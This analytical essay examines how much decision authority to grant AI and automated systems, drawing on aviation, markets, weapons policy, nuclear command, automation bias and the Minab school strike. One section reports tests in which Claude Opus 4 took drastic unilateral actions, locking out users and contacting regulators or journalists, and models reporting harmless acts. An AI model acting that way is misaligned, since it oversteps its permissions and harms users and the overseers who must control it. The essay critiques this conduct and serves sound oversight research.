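| Who gives it | The chief executive signs and the energy regulator countersigns. The AI may not pass the authority to another program. |
| Trigger | One alarm, plus a reading from a separate network that shows switches moving without a work order. If no switches are moving, the AI waits up to ten minutes for the second detector and isolates only if that sounds too. |
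| Permitted actions | Warn engineers and hospitals, isolate the section where the alarm arose for ten minutes, and ask for approval of a full shutdown. |
| Forbidden actions | Shut down the whole grid without a named engineer's approval, isolate more than one section a day without approval, or change its own thresholds. |
| Place and duration | The operator's own network, for six months. The grant lapses early if anyone replaces the AI model, a detector or major equipment. |
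| Who can revoke it | Any duty engineer or the regulator, at once, with a switch that the AI cannot operate. Only the two signatories can restore it. |
| Lost contact | The AI tries the backup control room and then the regulator's duty officer. If nobody answers and both detectors still sound, it may extend the isolation once, by ten minutes. It then reconnects the section. |

Under the last row of the grant, losing contact gives the AI ten more minutes and no new powers. Silence is some evidence of an attack, because an intruder may well cut the control room's communications. But if the AI could shut everything down whenever the alarms sounded and nobody answered, an attacker who wanted a blackout would only have to trip the detectors and cut a telephone line. This limit does mean that an attack lasting more than twenty minutes would succeed if every engineer were out of reach. Paying for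 another person to answer the phone at night is a better remedy for that than a wider grant.

### Collision warnings in the air

Airliners already carry a system whose instructions override those of an air traffic controller. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether two are on course to collide. If they are, it instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend, usually less than 40 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves, though some newer Airbus aircraft can fly it automatically.

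On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Swiss controller handling them was working alone at two screens. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 36 seconds later, killing all 71 people aboard.

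Germany's accident investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an aid, while other pilots had learned to put TCAS first. Either rule might have saved both aircraft if both crews had followed it. A near-collision over Japan in January 2001 had already exposed the same conflict.

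In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, made explicit that pilots must follow a command from TCAS, the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, even when a controller orders the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports the command, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions to turn, climb or descend until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

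This grant of authority is narrow. TCAS commands only vertical movements, warnings of a stall or of approaching ground take precedence over it, and its authority ends after less than a minute. It also deserves priority because it has fresher data than the controller's radar, coordinates both aircraft, and has been used in flight for decades. The grid AI has no comparable advantages, so if an engineer orders it to reconnect a section, it should reconnect. But the grid operator should copy aviation's practice of telling everyone beforehand whose order takes priority.

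### Published triggers on the stock market

American stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. They halt it again at 13%, and at 20% they close for the day. The 7% and 13% halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. Nobody has to decide during the panic whether the fall is large enough to stop trading, and traders know the rule in advance. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

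In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell about 9% and largely recovered within the hour. This did not trigger a market-wide trading halt, which then required a 10% fall. Regulators later lowered the threshold to 7% and switched to the broader S&P 500 index.

China's version, introduced in January 2016, lasted four trading days. The exchanges paused trading after a 5% fall and closed for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January they closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme that evening. Many observers blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders sell early because they fear the halt will trap them. This effect is hard to prove because Chinese shares were already falling, but setting the triggers only two percentage points apart surely made things worse.

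A trading halt is a fair model for isolating part of the grid because it is mild and expires by itself. It is a poor model for a full shutdown because a patient on a ventilator cannot wait 15 minutes for power, as investors usually can for trading to resume.

### When delegation is worth the risk

Missile defence is the clearest case for giving authority in advance. A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 900 metres per second, the missile arrives 31 seconds later. If the crew insist on discussing each target, they may lose the ship. A commander who switches on automatic defence beforehand has still made a decision, with more time to think than anyone will have once the missile appears.

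In 2024 the fastest network intruder that the security company CrowdStrike recorded took 51 seconds to get from the first computer to another. Disconnecting a laptop for an hour does little harm if the alarm was false, so a company can reasonably let software do it without a person's approval.

A September 2026 Pentagon memorandum on defences against drones tells commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Where tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals instead of withholding permission until the paperwork is complete. The memorandum concerns how fast equipment reaches the troops, not what an AI may decide, but this kind of approval suits both problems.

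Speed alone does not justify a wide grant of authority, though. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American jet, killing three airmen. Automatic defence is easiest to justify where a mistake would destroy only a machine, a crew is watching, and the area is small enough for friendly aircraft to avoid.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban these weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

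Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. Each weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.

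Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks do not need the senior review if an operator supervises them and they attack only objects, not people. The directive also excludes cyber operations, so it would not apply if a military AI hacked an enemy's power grid and switched it off, even though the blackout might kill more people than a missile would.

The main weakness is the word "appropriate", which the department has never clearly defined. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026 is meant to make it more definite, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require that operators be able to supervise the system, intervene and take manual control. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons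 work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

The directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the order to 5 June and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. According to Just Security, the update was still pending in late July. The deadline fell on 3 September. There is no public sign of a new text, so the 2023 version is the one to use.

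The same memorandum also limits who can revoke an AI's authority. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from losing a tool during a battle. It also removes one of the few outsiders who could switch off a malfunctioning model, so the chain of command needs a reliable way to revoke the AI's authority.

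### Nuclear authority without the president

US President Eisenhower feared that a surprise attack might kill him or cut him off from his forces. Between 1956 and 1959 he approved instructions that gave certain senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons when an attack left no time to reach the president or his successor. The first instructions covered air defence, and later ones allowed retaliation. The National Security Archive has since published many of the documents.

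The grants went to people, but a grant to a machine could have the same faults. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that commanders in the Pacific had passed their authority on to subordinates, some of whom were regularly out of radio contact. Those subordinates could have mistaken a radio failure for the start of a war.

Later instructions, code-named Furtherance, defined their trigger poorly. They called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Johnson had them changed in October 1968 so that a conventional attack would no longer lead to a nuclear response, and the response would not have to target both countries.

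#### What is disputed about Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which went on duty in 1985. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the General Staff had failed, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

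Early Western reports described Perimeter as closer to a doomsday machine that would fire by itself. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, told Hoffman that the leadership had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. In other descriptions the computers have a larger role, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed, but nobody has published a reliable account of what it can now do without its crew.

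Perimeter's defenders make a serious argument that leaders do not have to launch on an early warning that may be false if they trust their forces to retaliate even after the leaders' own deaths. In 1983 a working system like this might have made a report from Petrov less dangerous. Under the grid grant, lost contact is a reason to do little, whereas under Perimeter it is one of the conditions for passing on the power to launch. That is defensible only because someone must also have switched the system on and bombs must have gone off. It would be much harder to defend if software also made the last decision, since a sensor error could then start the war the system is meant to deter.

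In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former US officials, Jordan Schneider says that by the time a colonel has to decide whether to fire, a country is already in a terrible position, whoever or whatever makes the decision. He thinks AI can help more at an earlier stage, by making such a situation less likely.

### Keeping the nuclear decision for people

There is a strong case for never delegating a nuclear launch to a machine. A launch is irreversible, there are almost no real cases to test a system on, and, as the launch-on-warning calculation showed, it may save no one. In 2022 the Biden administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Britain and France adopted similar policies.

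The statement that Biden and Xi made on 16 November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which it says humans should control. It does not mention the work that informs the decision. If an AI misread satellite data and a president launched nuclear weapons because of it, the launch would still be consistent with the statement. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call it an agreement. The two sides put the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting, and neither has a way to check whether the other is complying.

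Congress went a little further in the defence act for fiscal 2025, which made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The policy has no penalty attached. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to ban AI from nuclear targeting too, but the Arms Control Association reports that the draft leaves this out. Under that draft, a president might choose freely from a list of targets that an AI had drawn up.

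On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the resolution, member states demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear powers to publish policies that would put this into practice. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations. RSIS, a Singapore research institute, found that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

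Washington, London and Paris probably opposed the resolution because of its scope, even though they had announced its principle themselves. The resolution covers whole systems, including the radios and warning computers, and links the matter to nuclear disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia had also opposed a general resolution on military AI a month earlier. The committee passed that one by 166 to 5. Assembly resolutions do not bind states. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* reports that India told a UN committee in October 2026 that it supports the principle that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons.

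People who agree about AI's role in the final decision still disagree about its role in the steps before it. Chris McGuire, the other former official on ChinaTalk, calls a ban on AI throughout nuclear command "profoundly wrong", because AI could greatly improve early warning. Daryl Kimball warns in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that faster systems may weaken human oversight of the plans as well as of the decision. He quotes the head of US nuclear forces as saying in March that AI is now "integral" to the command's mission of analysing data. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work. These accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that AI will influence nuclear decisions through briefing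 papers long before anyone proposes to let it launch a missile. That raises a question about human review, namely whether a president who reads those papers is really in control.

### Should authority grow with evidence?

*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI earn its authority in steps, whereas most of these rules assume that somebody decides once what a machine may do. The paper covers agents that analyse satellite images after floods, fires and earthquakes, where a confident but wrong map can send rescuers to the wrong village. At the first step, the agent only finds images. At later steps it drafts maps for an analyst to edit, then runs longer analyses with checkpoints, then produces finished maps for approval. At the last step it acts without approval, which the paper would allow only for minor tasks such as screening out cloudy pictures.

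An agent moves up one step at a time by passing tests:

1. It answers benchmark questions several times over, including some that the images cannot answer.
2. It repeats past emergencies using only the images available at the time, and the testers compare its maps with those the analysts delivered.
3. It runs during live emergencies, but nobody releases its output.
4. Its maps go through the normal quality checks, and the service counts how many fail.
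5. It handles low-risk tasks alone, and loses that permission if its performance drifts.

If the AI fails a test, it moves back down. Repeated runs matter because an average hides unreliability. An agent that is right 90% of the time on a task has only a 59% chance of getting it right five times in a row.

Angelidis and colleagues then looked at twelve published benchmark studies and found that hardly any measure what the first test requires. One repeated its runs, three included unanswerable questions, and none measured calibration. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the solvable tasks, getting 55% right, but it rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while o4-mini rejected 90%. On another benchmark, the best agents trailed a reference solution by 7 percentage points on the shortest tasks and by 56 on the longest.

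They conclude that current evidence supports only the two lowest steps. The twelve studies are a selection, and many of the models in them are now old, so newer ones might do better. But nobody has published a test of a satellite agent on past or live emergencies, and the burden of proof should lie with whoever wants to move one to a higher step.

The grid AI could advance only partway through the same stages of authority. If it ran silently alongside the engineers for a year, it would raise about nine false alarms and encounter, on average, fewer than one real attack. The operator would soon learn whether it isolates sections too often, but would need about 23 years to see how it handles 20 real attacks. Simulated attacks can supply some of the missing evidence, so a good record can justify letting the AI isolate a section but is weak support for letting it shut down the region.

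#### The authority ceiling

In finance, Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, ties authority to a different kind of evidence, namely whether a bank can later show how its AI reached a decision. He distinguishes four levels: the AI assists, recommends, acts with approval or acts autonomously. The higher the level, the more a bank must be able to prove afterwards. An AI may be able to approve commercial loans by itself, but Han argues that the bank should not let it do so beyond the point where an examiner could reconstruct the decisions. He calls this limit the authority ceiling. He defines a "verifiability gap" as the proof required minus the proof available, or zero if the bank has enough:

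gap = max(0, proof required − proof available)

If a bank's evidence does not support the authority it has given an AI, the bank can keep better evidence or reduce that authority. Buying a more capable model does not solve the problem. In Han's experiment on real credit data, a routine update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lending threshold. An auditor who had only the updated model could not reproduce the original refusal. Han therefore wants fresh authorisation after any material change to the model, to how its parts work together or to the evidence kept, as well as on scheduled dates.

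The formula is less exact than it looks because there is no agreed unit for proof, and Han presents most of the theory as propositions for others to test. He also shows that reproducibility is not enough, since a system that no longer distinguishes between applicants can give the same answer every time. Still, the rule on changes is sound, and the Pentagon's directive already requires something similar for weapons. This rule is why the grid grant lapses when anyone replaces the model.

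### An AI that has no grant

An AI sometimes comes across what looks like a crime or a disaster when nobody has authorised it to intervene. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests published in May 2025, describes how the model acted in such situations. When testers gave it a scenario with serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a computer's command line, and instructions to take initiative or act boldly, it often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or sending evidence to journalists and the police. In one published example, it tried to email the US Food and Drug Administration about an invented drug company that was apparently falsifying trial data.

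Anthropic said that earlier models had done this too, though less readily. The card gives no rate, and the instructions practically invited the behaviour, so it is poor evidence about what Claude does in an ordinary office. But it does show that an operator who writes a vague phrase such as "act boldly" may authorise far more than they meant to.

When Anthropic released Petri, an automated tool for testing models, in October 2025, it said that some models had tried during tests to report companies for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the sea. The models seemed to respond to the appearance of wrongdoing, whether or not anyone was being hurt.

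Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 statement of how the company wants the model to behave, rules out almost all unauthorised reporting of misconduct for now. Anthropic accepts that such reporting could be right in principle, as a last resort in severe cases, but does not think Claude's judgment is good enough yet. The constitution gives several reasons for caution about acting alone. Claude often sees only part of a situation, and it may be unable to check a claim, take time to think or consult a colleague. Someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it into acting. A chain of plausible steps can lead it to a harmful conclusion. Because many copies of the model run at once, the same mistake can happen in many places.

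The last reason is the strongest. Suppose an AI carries out 100 million tasks a year, one in a million involves a real and serious crime, and it recognises crimes as well as the grid detector recognises attacks. It would report 99 real crimes and about 100,000 innocent people. A human employee who wrongly reports a manager does harm once. This calculation holds even though Anthropic also has a commercial reason for caution, since few companies would buy an assistant that might report them to the police.

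One objection is that an AI under such a rule may stand by during a catastrophe. Anthropic replies that Claude can still raise concerns, refuse to help or stop what it is doing. Suppose a second AI at the grid company, one that only plans maintenance, notices signs of an attack and has found a password that would let it open the switches. It can warn the control room, refuse to send a crew into danger and stop any work that might help the intruder. That should usually be enough, because the engineers can check the warning and have far better tools.

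Warning someone, refusing or stopping will not always be enough. Nobody may read the warning, or the person who reads it may be the attacker. Refusing achieves nothing if another program will do the job. Stopping can cause harm, as when Cruise's driverless car pulled over with a pedestrian trapped underneath it. Anthropic advises Claude to object before a task begins rather than abandon it halfway, just as a surgeon should raise concerns before an operation rather than stop partway through. Anthropic also acknowledges in Claude's constitution that ruling out rogue action means ruling it out even where it would have been right, and that the resulting losses may not be small.

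That is a real drawback, but letting the maintenance AI use the password would be worse, because the same permission would apply whenever it was mistaken or deceived. It would be better for the operator to give its AI systems a more limited permission in advance. For example, it could let any of them warn the regulator's duty officer if the control room does not respond within five minutes. Anthropic's constitution already allows Claude to report a concern through a channel approved by someone with the authority to do so. A mistaken warning would take up only a few minutes of the duty officer's time, so the AI would not need to be nearly sure of an attack before sending one.

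## Does approval by a human solve the problem?

Under the grid grant, the AI can ask for a full shutdown, but a named engineer has to approve it. Directive 3000.09 and the Biden–Xi statement also rely on human judgment or control. Human approval protects the public only if the person can tell a good request from a bad one and is free to refuse a bad one.

### What a person can add

An engineer may know things that no detector measures. She may remember that contractors are replacing switches at a substation tonight, or that a heatwave has filled the hospitals, so a blackout would do more harm than usual. A designer can give the AI some of this information, but only the kinds the designer anticipated. In 1983, Petrov doubted the computer's missile warning mainly because he had learned from his briefings that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles.

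A person can also refuse on moral grounds. A pilot may see children near a lawful target and decide not to fire, even when orders permit it. This safeguard is unreliable, since people have approved many atrocities, but requiring several people's consent gives each of them a chance to stop the action. Human reviewers also differ from one another, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. If fifty control rooms use the same AI model, one flaw could produce fifty mistaken requests for a blackout, but fifty engineers are unlikely to share the same error unless they all rely on the same screen.

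### What an approver needs

Suppose one alarm has sounded and the AI asks to shut down the grid. The chance of an attack is 9.0%. If the engineer sees only the alarm and the AI's summary of it, her approval adds no evidence, so the chance is still 9.0%.

She needs independent information. Suppose she phones a substation where the staff would notice tampering in 90% of attacks and would wrongly report it in 5% of false alarms. A report of tampering multiplies the odds of an attack by 18 (90% ÷ 5%), which raises the probability from 9.0% to 64%. If the staff see nothing wrong, it falls to about 1%. A probability of 64% is still below the 82.6% that a full shutdown requires when the stakes are equal, so after a report of tampering she should keep the section isolated and go on checking.

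The ten-minute isolation gives her time for the call. To judge the answer, she also has to know what tampering looks like and how often the detector is wrong. With about ten alarms a year shared among several shifts, she will get little practice unless the operator runs drills.

She must also be able to refuse without being punished. Suppose that refusing a request during a real attack would end her career, while approving a needless blackout would lead only to an awkward meeting. If she considers the first outcome 20 times as bad for her, it is in her interest to approve whenever the chance of an attack is above 4.8%, even if the written threshold is 82.6%. Punishing only needless blackouts would instead lead her to refuse too often. The operator should judge her decision by what she could have known at the time.

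### How many minutes does each decision get?

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 actions in a day and eight reviewers each work ten hours without a break. Together they have 4,800 minutes, or 4.8 minutes for each proposal. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, they can check 160 proposals. They must either leave the other 840 unchecked or check all 1,000 badly. Checking every proposal properly would take 50 reviewers, or the same eight working for more than six days.

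AI makes this shortage more likely because it speeds up proposals more than checking. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes for the US military, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff select targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report that 20 people in an American army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. This saves a lot of labour, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

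Review can be a formality even when reviewers have time. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected fighters in Gaza, described officers approving targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, giving each officer more time would have changed little, because the officers were applying a threshold their commanders had set.

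### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or even despite contrary evidence. It can lead a person to follow bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

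In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues give this as an example of people wrongly rejecting a machine's output, and write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. The US military's inquiry supports a narrower claim, that Aegis recorded the plane climbing while crew members reported it descending towards the ship. On either account, the crew would have done better to believe the data on their screens.

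#### Aircraft recognition in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and that this source was either thoroughly tested or still in testing. In fact, the researchers had scripted the advice and made it right or wrong at random.

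Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from the supposed AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to rely on it too much.

The pattern is plausible, but changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who does little better than guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The study is therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much. More hopefully, among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their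 background in AI increased.

#### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where looking carefully would reveal the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. These percentages appear to count every easier round with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. In a statistical model that used only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

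The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between them. The cadets' result is encouraging because it suggests that people can learn to trust a system about as much as it deserves. But the experiment cannot show that military training made the difference, because the cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the public, and were much better at recognising aircraft (77% right in practice, against 52% for the public). The gap between the groups persisted, though, when the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

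Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The 45% is probably much too high, because the total used to calculate it seems to include rounds in which the cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed. Keeping a correct answer in those rounds would have counted as rejecting good advice. If 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in four ninths of them, they would have received it in about 524 rounds, close to the reported total of 516.

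#### Doctors, and the cases where review helped

Professional experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 breast scans with suggestions from a supposed AI. The least experienced readers classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

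Qazi and colleagues (2025) used output from a real language model, GPT-4o, in a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The researchers gave one group access to sound recommendations on six cases, and inserted errors into three of the six for the other group. Average diagnostic scores were 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The training clearly did not fully protect the doctors, although GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models make different mistakes. A better model could make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

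Human review helps in some tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. But the combination tended to do better where people were stronger than the AI. In one bird-identification task, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. The bird experts could tell when to overrule the AI. In a task about fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. An operator should therefore test whether its reviewers improve the AI's decisions before relying on them as a safeguard.

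### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. An initial US military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Much of what has since emerged about the cause comes from unnamed officials describing a fuller inquiry whose findings the Pentagon has not released, so parts of the account could change.

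It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. When teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. One father picked up his ten-year-old son, left for the supermarket and heard the explosions about ten minutes later, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. It estimates that between 157 and 168 people died, while Iranian officials say more than 175 did.

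#### A school still listed as a military building

The school building had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy. Between 2013 and 2016, workers fenced it off, removed watchtowers and opened three public entrances, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The school had a website, and its painted walls and sports field were visible in commercial satellite images. The US Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the target data, still listed the school as part of the base.

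At least one American analyst had noticed the change and, in 2019, recorded it in a system not connected to the main database for selecting targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. A US official told the Associated Press that the people who prepared the targets did not know the building was a school.

Senior commanders had also received warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was out of date. Officials told CNN that the commanders ignored these warnings for "expediency" and that this led directly to the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). This is the most serious allegation against the commanders, but no released document confirms it, and it is unclear whether any warning mentioned Minab.

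The schedule left little time to recheck the targets. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg, in an investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, that this left less time to finalise the list. Using Maven, staff did in minutes much of the target list preparation that had taken hours in earlier wars.

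No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for this work by about 90%, and the team at Central Command, which ran the attack, had gone from ten people to one. Review by these teams had become routine but was not compulsory. The officials could not say whether it would have caught the error. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon specialist, told the Associated Press that the military's list of protected sites was known to be out of date when he worked there, and that the cuts then stopped efforts to update it.

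#### What the people and the software did

People approved this strike. American targets normally pass through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. There is no public evidence that Maven chose the school by itself or launched anything. Just Security reports that officials thought it unlikely that the error came from AI. The false label was years old, and staff entered it into Maven with the rest of the target data.

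Having several reviewers gave little protection because they apparently all relied on the same label. If the file describes a building as naval, a lawyer will reasonably conclude that it is a lawful target. The next reviewer sees the lawyer's approval and has one more reason not to check the label. NORAD's displays suffered the same kind of common-cause failure in 1979, but the officers there checked the sensors directly.

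Maven may still have contributed. According to the officials, some Central Command staff relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. If the account is accurate, the staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. Neither aircraft experiment could measure such errors, because participants always gave their own answer before receiving any advice.

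Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. Palantir could be right about its contract even if the staff relied on a check that Maven never performed. The designers and commanders should have made sure every user knew what the software did not check.

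Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already found some anomalies. It could prevent another strike like the one in Minab, but it also gives staff a better reason to assume that a target without a flag is safe to strike. Palantir or the Pentagon should publish how often the feature misses known errors.

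#### The response

President Trump has repeatedly cast doubt on American responsibility. "I don't think it was us," he said in June, and in July he told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. But there is strong evidence that the United States was responsible. Fragments from the site were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. Officials involved in the inquiry said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American.

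Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The location explains why American forces attacked the compound, but not why they treated the school building as part of it.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians. The mission's report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes. The Pentagon declined to comment on it and says the United States never deliberately targets civilians.

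Central Command also delayed a review that might have helped prevent further mistakes. After a notable strike, analysts usually examine all the available intelligence to establish what happened. CNN's sources said that as of early July nobody had ordered this for Minab, and only a few officers could see the interviews from the inquiry, even though American forces were still attacking Iran. One source said the analysts could not begin while the independent inquiry was under way. The inquiry may justify protecting witnesses' statements, but Central Command could still tell every targeting team to recheck old labels while it continued.

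In October, officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months and that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. By early December there was no public sign that the report had been released. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the report, and Democrats plan wide-ranging investigations of the war when they take control of Congress in January, according to Yeni Şafak's *US Army major files whistleblower complaint over Iran strike that killed six*.

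### Which remedies would have helped?

A mandatory recheck of old data addresses the known error most directly. Before anyone approves a fixed target, a person would have to look at a recent image and record what the building is used for now. The software could block approval until that entry exists. Requiring a recent date on the file is not enough, because a clerk can update the date without looking at anything.

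The laws of war already require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Under American doctrine, targeting officers should not simply accept a label from a database. Outdated information had already led American bombers to hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three people. The head of the CIA later testified that an intelligence officer had doubted the target before the strike, but his doubts did not stop it. As with the analyst's note about Minab, someone had the right information, but it did not reach a person who would act on it.

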